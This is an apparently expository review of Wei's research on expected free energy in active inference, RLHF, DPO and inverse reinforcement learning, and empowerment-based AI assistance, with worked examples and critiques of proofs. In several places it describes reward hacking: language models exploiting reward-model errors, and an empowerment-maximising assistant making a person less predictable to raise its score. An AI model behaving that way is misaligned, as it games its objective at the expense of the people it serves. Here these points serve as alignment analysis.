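$J$ is the expected total reward and $\pi^*$ is the Bayes-optimal policy. $\mathbb{E}_*$ averages over the beliefs and actions under $\pi^*$, and $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ over those under the EFE policy. The advantage $A$ is the value the EFE agent assigns to an action minus the value it assigns to the action it rates highest, so it is never positive. $D$ is the amount by which the agent undervalues the future because it ignores the next observation.

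The game has no discounting, so totals replace the averages. The open-loop planner has no information term. Its plan undervalues the first look by 6 and its advantage term is −1, so its loss is 5. An EFE agent with $\lambda=0.1$ looks twice and has a loss of 1. Its two planning errors cancel, its advantage term is −0.26, and the extra information adds 1.26.

Wei's main theorem then puts upper limits on the losses of the open-loop and EFE agents:

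$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi^{\text{open}})\;\le\;\frac{\varepsilon_A}{1-\gamma}+\frac{(C+1)\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\varepsilon_{IG}$$

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi^{\mathrm{EFE}})\;\le\;\frac{\varepsilon_A}{1-\gamma}+\frac{(C+1)\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\varepsilon_{IG}-\frac{C+1}{1-\gamma}\,\varepsilon_{IG}$$

Here $\varepsilon_A$ is the average size of the open-loop agent's advantage term, and $\varepsilon_{IG}$ is the average information gain per step, both measured under the Bayes-optimal policy. $C$ is an upper bound on how much more often the other agents reach any belief and action than the Bayes-optimal agent does. The second limit is lower, which Wei describes as a linear improvement in regret, the reward lost compared with the best policy.

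But a smaller upper bound on the loss doesn't prove a smaller loss, so the EFE agent could still do worse than the open-loop agent. The theorem also assumes, without proof, that the EFE agent's advantage term is no larger than the open-loop agent's. Wei expects this because the bonus encourages information seeking, but an agent that values information far too highly can violate the assumption.

The improvement is also small. The bonus reduces the information part of the limit by the fraction $(1-\gamma)/(\gamma R_{\max})$. Since the reward in the theorem is the logarithm of the preference distribution, its average size is at least the entropy of the observations. The theorem requires this entropy to be at least 2 nats, so $R_{\max}$ is at least 2. The reduction is therefore at most 5.6% when $\gamma=0.9$ and 0.5% when $\gamma=0.99$.

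The 2 nats come from an assumption that every step provides at least that much information. Wei needs it to replace $\sqrt{2\,IG}$ with $IG$, which is valid only when $IG$ is 2 or more. For the first look in the game, $\sqrt{2\,IG}$ is 0.62, over three times the gain of 0.193. Gaining 2 nats from an observation requires at least eight possible states and eight possible observations, and the state has to become uncertain again after every step. A fresh roll of an eight-sided die each time would just qualify. Wei regards this as a pessimistic setting, because in many real problems the uncertainty fades after a few steps. The theorem covers neither those easier problems nor the game.

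The most serious problem is in the proof. In the lemma, the EFE agent's information gain increases its loss, and the Bayes-optimal agent's information gain reduces it. The proof takes absolute values of each agent's terms separately, then subtracts the gain from the largest possible planning error in both cases. For the EFE agent, this step requires $D$ to be non-negative on the agent's own path, but Wei's assumptions ensure that only on the Bayes-optimal path.

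The comparison changes if we grant that $D$ is never negative and keep the original signs. The open-loop agent's loss is then at most $\gamma R_{\max}\varepsilon_{IG}/(1-\gamma)^2$, and the EFE agent's bound is higher by $(C-1)\varepsilon_{IG}/(1-\gamma)$, where $C$ is at least 1. Which agent has the lower bound therefore depends on the derivation. The theorem doesn't establish that epistemic value improves the policy, although the game shows that it can when it is weighted correctly.

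### Writing down what the agent should prefer

The theorem's most practical assumption for a designer is about preferences. Wei requires that, on average under the Bayes-optimal policy, a new observation raises pragmatic value by more than it lowers the information left to gain. Pragmatic value rises because the agent can adapt its action to the observation; if the action were fixed in advance, the average change would be zero. Since the Bayes-optimal policy is hard to know beforehand, Wei suggests making the differences in reward large enough to meet the requirement. This is safe advice for a sophisticated agent, but a standard EFE agent in the guessing game stops looking once the weight on reward passes 0.193.

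A preference distribution can also mean something different from a reward function. When the agent can see the state, minimising the EFE means matching the distribution of outcomes to the preferred one. Suppose a designer assigns a good outcome a probability of 99% and a bad one 1%, only to express that the second is bad. One action always leads to the good outcome, and another leads to the bad one 1% of the time. A reward maximiser picks the safe action. An agent that minimises the EFE picks the risky one, because its outcome distribution matches the preferences exactly, while that of the safe action diverges from them by 0.01 nats.

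Doubling $\lambda$ lowers the preferred probability of the bad outcome to about 0.01%, and the agent then chooses the safe action. Wei therefore interprets $\lambda$ as setting how much variation around the best behaviour the designer allows. A designer who wants variety may prefer matching, but one who assigns bad outcomes small probabilities out of caution may be asking for them to happen occasionally.

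### Whether the EFE adds anything to reinforcement learning

Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, had already studied what happens as $\lambda$ grows without limit. They assume that the agent knows the reward and the dynamics and infers the state exactly. They prove that, in this limit, standard active inference maximises reward when it plans one step ahead, but not always when it plans further ahead. The guessing game fits this result, since the benefit of looking comes a step later. Sophisticated inference maximises reward over any finite number of steps.

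In this limit, the information term only breaks ties between equally rewarding plans. The sophisticated agent succeeds because it uses closed-loop planning, which reinforcement learning already has. Da Costa and colleagues show that the agent reproduces backward induction, a method of planning from the last decision to the first, which they trace to Ernst Zermelo's 1913 work on chess.

The case for the EFE is stronger when exact closed-loop planning takes too much computation, as it does in most large problems. An open-loop planner with an information bonus doesn't have to work out a separate plan for every possible observation. But Wei notes that information gain can also be hard to compute, and that researchers have long had other shortcuts. For instance, a robot navigation method from 1996 switches from pursuing the goal to reducing uncertainty, depending on how much uncertainty there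 is. An engineer can also add an information bonus to an ordinary reinforcement learning agent without adopting the rest of active inference.

The EFE may still be a good description of people. Da Costa and colleagues cite evidence that humans don't purely maximise reward, and that they explore both at random and in a directed way. In a model of human drivers, a bonus for information that sometimes leads to an unnecessary look could be an advantage. They also list studies in which active inference agents often matched or beat reinforcement learning on reward tasks, with marked improvements in volatile environments. However, they consider it an open question whether active inference can scale to the harder problems that reinforcement learning handles.

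Supporters also argue that the EFE follows from first principles, so nobody has to add curiosity by hand. According to Wei, one such derivation assumes that an agent's future actions and observations have matching entropy, and it remains open whether real environments satisfy this. Champion, Bowman and colleagues also find, in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, that the literature uses several formulas for the EFE that aren't equivalent.

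The formula in Wei's 2024 paper, pragmatic plus epistemic value, equals risk over observations plus ambiguity. Champion and colleagues find no rigorous justification for it in the literature. Wei's driver models use risk over hidden states plus ambiguity, which can be justified by assuming that the agent reaches its preferred states. This second formula can give a higher value than the first, so the two may rank actions differently, and Wei's results about one don't automatically apply to the other.

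Switching between the formulas can make a designer's preferences impossible to satisfy. In an example from Champion and colleagues, a sensor shows the right state 60% of the time, and the designer wants one of its two readings to appear 80% of the time. Even an agent that was always in the matching state would see that reading only 60% of the time. Solving for the state preferences that would produce 80% gives 2 and −1, which can't be probabilities. Agents that use only one kind of preference avoid the conflict. Champion and colleagues consider preferences over states the safer choice where the designer knows what the states mean, but designers often don't know this when a neural network learns its own hidden states.

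## What Wei says about aligning AI systems

Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer to every question, so companies train language models on people's examples and judgements. In *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), the model learns to give a high probability to responses that people wrote. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) trains the language model directly on the same comparisons, without a separate reward model.

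Wei discussed these methods in two blog posts in early 2024. In 2023 and 2025, Wei also wrote about modelling and assisting people. According to a notice on LatentObservations, its contents are unrelated to Wei's professional associations.

### What feedback adds to imitation

In a January 2024 post that also appeared on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers, Wei asked why anyone needs RLHF if supervised fine-tuning works well enough. One reason is *exposure bias*, the error that arises when a model trains on text people wrote but generates from its own output. Wei argues that both RLHF and inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) can reduce it. The other is that RLHF can produce better responses than the ones people wrote, which IRL can't do because it imitates an expert.

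Exposure bias matters because errors can compound. Suppose a model writes 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) and has a 0.001 chance of a mistake at each one, as long as the text so far looks like its training data. The chance of any mistake is then about 10%. In the worst case, the model never recovers from a mistake and gets every later token wrong. The worst-case bound on errors therefore grows with the square of the number of steps, and here it scales as $100^2\times 0.001=10$ errors. If people also label the model's own outputs, so that it learns to recover, the bound scales as $100\times 0.001=0.1$.

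Wei's steering agents showed the problem when they drifted out of the lane and didn't steer back. Language models rarely go that far off course. They are more likely to get stuck repeating a phrase, and Wei notes that researchers disagree about why. Some evidence suggests that language models can correct themselves, in which case the worst-case bound is too pessimistic for them.

IRL reduces exposure bias because it lowers the reward wherever the policy's simulated behaviour departs from the expert's. Simulating behaviour requires a dynamics model, which is trivial for text because the next state is just the text so far plus the new token. The program therefore can't mispredict the next state the way a driver can misjudge traffic, at least for the mechanics of writing. The drawback is that the program has to generate new responses every time it updates the reward, whereas RLHF can train the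 reward model once and then use it for a whole round of reinforcement learning.

Wei doubts that RLHF outperforms its data by much in practice. That would require a sufficiently accurate reward model and human examples that leave enough room for improvement. Wei thinks such a reward model is highly unlikely, because language models learn to exploit reward models' errors. He also points out that companies work hard to make their human examples good. In a chart from Meta's Llama 2 report, responses from a model trained only with supervised fine-tuning scored almost as well as those from the RLHF models. Wei concludes that much of the gain from RLHF may come from reducing exposure bias.

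The chart is weak evidence because the scores come from a reward model, which may miss the improvements in question. The doubt also applies only to rewards learned from human judgements. When a program can check an answer, as with a computer-checked proof, the reward can be accurate enough for a model to do much better than its human examples.

### Why comparisons don't correct unseen responses

Wei's February 2024 post asks whether DPO loses anything by leaving out the reward model. Both methods assume that a person's choice between two responses depends on the difference between their rewards:

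$$P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\frac{e^{R(x,y_w)}}{e^{R(x,y_w)}+e^{R(x,y_l)}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the preferred response and $y_l$ is the other one. RLHF then looks for a policy with a high reward that stays close to a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the fine-tuned model. A number $\beta$ sets how strongly it penalises the divergence between the two. The best policy is

$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

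DPO solves this formula for the reward, which equals $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The constant cancels when one reward is subtracted from another, so DPO can put this expression into the preference formula and train the policy as if it were a reward model. Wei shows that DPO's implicit reward then gets exactly the same updates as the RLHF reward model, provided both can represent the same reward functions and start from the same point.

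They also share a weakness. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, which all start with a reward of 0. The reference policy gives each a probability of one third, and $\beta$ is 1. A person prefers A to B, and nobody has judged C, which is gibberish. The table shows the rewards after one gradient step of size 1, and the probability of C under the best policy for those rewards.

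| Training | Reward of A | Reward of B | Reward of C | Probability of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 33% |
| A preferred to B | +0.50 | −0.50 | 0 | 31% |
| Imitating A | +0.67 | −0.33 | −0.33 | 21% |
| A preferred to B, then B to C | +0.50 | +0.12 | −0.62 | 16% |

Imitating A, as IRL does, raises A's reward and lowers the reward of every response in proportion to its current probability. Learning from a comparison amounts to imitating A and doing the reverse for B. The changes that apply to every response cancel, so C's reward stays the same. C has even become more likely relative to B, and the model now produces this gibberish 1.65 times as often as B, which a person looked at and judged only slightly worse than A.

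A real reward model is a neural network, so training on A and B will usually change its score for C too, but no training signal makes that change correct. Wei tried to fix DPO by returning to an explicit reward and full reinforcement learning, and found that the term still cancels. Training a model on its own outputs reduces exposure bias only if the reward scores those outputs correctly.

Wei concludes that designers should be conservative where the reward is uncertain, for instance by training several reward models and distrusting responses on which they disagree. Suppose two reward models agree on A and B after the first comparison but score C at +1 and −1. A designer who uses the lower score reduces C's probability to 14%. This safeguard fails if every model gives C the same wrong score. Being conservative also makes the system fall back on imitating the preferred responses, so Wei notes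 that those responses have to be good.

Wei also concludes that learning from feedback is *active learning*, in which choosing what to ask matters as much as how the program uses the answers. In the table's last row, asking a single question about C suppresses it more than imitating A does. Wei therefore thinks the debate between DPO and reinforcement learning is misplaced, and that collecting relevant feedback and iterating quickly matter more.

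The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a similar assumption in current practice, that the best comparisons are between responses from a recent version of the model being trained. It also reports that many teams now use feedback from AI systems because human data are hard to collect. This makes it easier to ask about C, but the answers are only as good as the AI judge. In 2024, Wei called the reliability of such artificial data dubious but acknowledged that it performed well in practice.

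### When the choice of method still matters

Later theory supports Wei's account of how RLHF and DPO are related, but not the claim that the choice between them hardly matters. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) first compares the two methods given unlimited data. Both find the best policy if the reward model can represent the true reward and the language model can represent that policy. If only the language model is too limited, RLHF finds the best policy it can represent, and DPO may not. If only the reward model is too limited, DPO has the advantage.

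DPO can reverse people's preferences. Suppose people prefer A to B and B to C, but a limited language model can only raise or lower A and C together. If most of the comparisons are between A and B, DPO raises A and C, so the model favours C over B. If most are between B and C, it lowers both, so the model favours B over A. RLHF with an accurate reward model would instead raise A and C only if they were better than B on average, however often each pair appears in the data. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, presented at ICLR in 2026, identifies both the reversed preferences and the sensitivity to which comparisons the dataset contains. Its remedy, AuxDPO, adds variables to DPO's objective to move the result towards the RLHF solution.

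Fresh feedback doesn't always solve this. Shi and colleagues prove that online DPO, which collects new comparisons as the model changes, can do worse than RLHF when the language model is too limited. But if the language model and the reward model are limited in matching ways, online DPO can beat both standard methods. So active data collection can matter more than the choice of algorithm, as Wei says, but it doesn't always.

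DPO can also need more data. Wei had suggested that a simpler reward function would take fewer comparisons to learn, and that DPO has no direct control over how complex its implicit reward is. Shi and colleagues construct a task in which only $k$ of $d$ features affect the reward. With $n$ comparisons, DPO's error is at least of order $d/n$, while a reward model that exploits this sparsity can achieve an error of about $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$. With 1,000 features, 5 of them relevant, and 5,000 comparisons, the bounds are 0.2 and 0.08, ignoring constants. But $d/n$ shrinks faster as $n$ grows, so beyond about 29,000 comparisons the bounds no longer imply that RLHF is better.

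### Richer models of the people who give feedback

All these methods treat a person's choice as a noisy report of reward. Wei's blog has a post from May 2023 titled *Bayesian Theory of Mind for RLHF: Towards Richer Human Models for Alignment*. It is probably where Wei studied a preference model that the February 2024 post dates to about that time:

$$P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi(y_w\mid x)+\pi(y_l\mid x)}$$

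In this model, $\pi$ is the distribution of responses that the person would like to see, which resembles active inference's preference distribution. Someone who would want a short answer 60% of the time and a long one 20% of the time chooses the short one in 75% of comparisons between the two. Wei likes the model because it makes sense as cognitive science and includes ordinary reward modelling as a special case. He suggests extending it to a mixture of several distributions, so that a program could represent a group in which some people want short answers and others want detail, instead of averaging their preferences.

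The formula leaves out people's beliefs, which were central to Wei and colleagues' 2023 work on robust IRL. Recent research suggests that beliefs affect feedback too. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) examines what the people comparing behaviours believe about the agent's abilities. In its main example, a car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. The short road is better for a car that drives perfectly, but a less capable car may go over the edge.

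They illustrate the point with a choice between a safe action worth 0 and a risky one that leads to a second decision, where the agent either wins 10 or loses 10. If the person thinks the agent will decide correctly 90% of the time, the risky action seems to be worth 8, so the person prefers it. If the trained agent is right only 30% of the time, the action is worth −4. The resulting policy is then worse than playing safe, even though the person knows the rewards and judges honestly.

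In a study with human participants, Dandekar and colleagues found that changing people's beliefs about an agent's abilities significantly changed their preferences. In their simulations, people who assumed that the agent would act optimally were often making a mistake. The best belief is one that leads to the best policy training can produce from the available comparisons. They also proved that if a person's estimate is off by $\delta$ for a single action, the trained policy loses at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The proof assumes noise-free preferences and a policy that obeys all of them. The ideal belief may also be unknown in advance.

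These results support the call for richer human models in the title of Wei's post, although Wei's IRL work concerns beliefs about the environment rather than about the agent. They also raise the same problem as the example of the driver who keeps a small gap. A person who prefers the inland road may dislike cliffs or distrust the car, and a single comparison is consistent with both explanations. It may be easier to tell people what the agent can do than to infer what they assumed about it.

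### Helping people without inferring a reward

In *Empowerment* (April 2025), Wei examined a proposal to avoid reward inference. The usual theory of AI assistance is cooperative IRL, in which a person knows the reward, the AI doesn't, and both try to maximise it. The AI forms beliefs about the reward by watching the person, and may ask questions, such as whether they want a short or a detailed answer. But it can infer the wrong reward, or exploit errors in the one it has learned.

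An assistant based on *empowerment* instead tries to increase the influence that a person's actions have on what happens later. The measure is the mutual information between the person's action $a^H$ and a future state $s^+$:

$$I(a^H;s^+)=H(s^+)-H(s^+\mid a^H)$$

Suppose a person on a grid is equally likely to try to move in any of four directions. If blocks surround them, they stay put whichever way they try to move, and their empowerment is 0. If an assistant clears all the blocks, each action leads to a different square, and their empowerment is $\ln 4$, or 1.39 nats. The assistant has helped without knowing where they want to go. The formula for empowerment has the same form as the one for epistemic value, but it measures a person's control over the world instead of what an agent learns about it.

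Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, tested this objective on a grid with obstacles and in the cooking game Overcooked. According to Wei, they also offer a proof that empowerment gives a lower limit on the reward a person obtains, if the person tends to choose actions with higher expected reward:

$$\sqrt{\text{total empowerment}}\;\le\;\frac{\alpha}{e}\times\text{expected total reward}$$

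where $\alpha$ measures how consistently the person picks better actions. Wei found gaps in the argument. One step relies on a standard inequality for information that passes along a chain of causes, but the order of the chain may be wrong. Another step multiplies an upper limit by a number that is at most 1, which can make the limit too low. The proof also assumes that total reward never exceeds 1, which fails if someone can collect reward repeatedly. Wei concludes that the result does hold when the person has a single goal worth 1 and can reach it with the assistant's help.

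Wei also writes that the bound implies that maximising empowerment maximises human reward, whether or not the bound is tight. This claim is too strong, because a lower bound guarantees some reward when empowerment is high, but reward can also be high when empowerment is low. Suppose someone has reached their goal, and the assistant can predict with certainty from their past behaviour that they will stay there. Their next action carries no information, so their empowerment is 0 although they have everything they want. An assistant that maximises empowerment would get a higher score by making their behaviour less predictable.

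The method may also require inference. Wei argues that the assistant needs a model of a person to estimate how that person's actions affect the future, and that training builds this model into the assistant's policy. If the person acts on a reward, the assistant has to learn something about that reward, even though no part of the program is labelled a reward model.

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, an ICML 2026 paper, has since applied the idea to language models. It presents Empower, a method that fine-tunes an assistant using only human-written text. The assistant is meant to hand back control at important decisions instead of finishing the whole task itself. This is an advantage over an assistant that only maximises its estimate of what the user wants. But empowering one person can disempower another, for example when two people share a thermostat, and the objective doesn't determine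 whose control should count.

### Active inference as an approach to alignment

Wei uses active inference to model drivers and analyse planning, but doesn't present it as a solution to alignment. In a July 2023 post, Wei argued that using one objective for perception and action would probably make agents simpler and better at their tasks. Wei also concluded there that an active inference agent's success at a task depends on whether its designer can specify a good prior, meaning the preferences built into its plans. In a LessWrong comment posted as ran w, Wei wrote "I am still thinking about it" about how this view relates to safety and alignment.

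Other researchers make the stronger case for alignment through active inference. In *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (2024), Da Costa and colleagues propose agents that learn a world model that includes people's preferences, and sketch a mathematical version of Asimov's laws of robotics. In *The Missing Reward* (2025), Bo Wen argues that a drive to minimise free energy could replace rewards that people have to design. Alex Kiefer's *Intrinsic Motivation as Constrained Entropy Maximization* (2025) treats active inference and empowerment as related accounts of motivation that doesn't depend on learned rewards, but it is more a theory of agents than a plan for aligning them. In AXRP's *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (2024), Kulveit discusses how close language models come to being active inference agents, which is a separate question from how to align them.

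The main objection is that writing preferences as probabilities doesn't determine which preferences to write. A designer can turn any reward function, including a harmful one, into a preference distribution, and must then also choose the reward weight λ. RLHF already specifies preferences as probabilities, and it still suffers from wrong rewards and unseen responses. Its objective is mathematically the same as making the model's responses match a preference distribution proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{R/\beta}$. For a single response with no hidden state, minimising expected free energy means the same thing.

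The best reply is that an agent can infer the preferences as part of its model of people, so nobody has to write them down. The agent can remain uncertain about them and ask questions because the answers have epistemic value. However, a cooperative IRL assistant will also ask when the answer is worth the trouble, without a separate bonus for information. Preferences are also hard to infer in cases like the gambler, who may bet out of enjoyment or because of a mistake about the odds.

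The LessWrong user winstonne posted a bolder argument, that goal alignment will follow if people and AIs share their models of the world. Sharing facts would help with the gambler, since an AI and a person who agree on the odds can rule out a mistake about them. But two people who agree on the odds can still disagree about whether to gamble. To handle such cases, winstonne includes ethics in what people and AIs would share, but agreement about ethics is much of what alignment researchers are trying to achieve.

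Preference distributions do have a practical advantage when the designer fits them to examples of good behaviour. Probabilities must add up to one, so making those examples more probable makes everything else less probable, as imitating A did to C. An agent with such preferences avoids unfamiliar outcomes by default, whereas learning a reward from comparisons may leave the reward for those outcomes unchanged. The drawback is that the agent also tends to avoid good responses that nobody has written yet.
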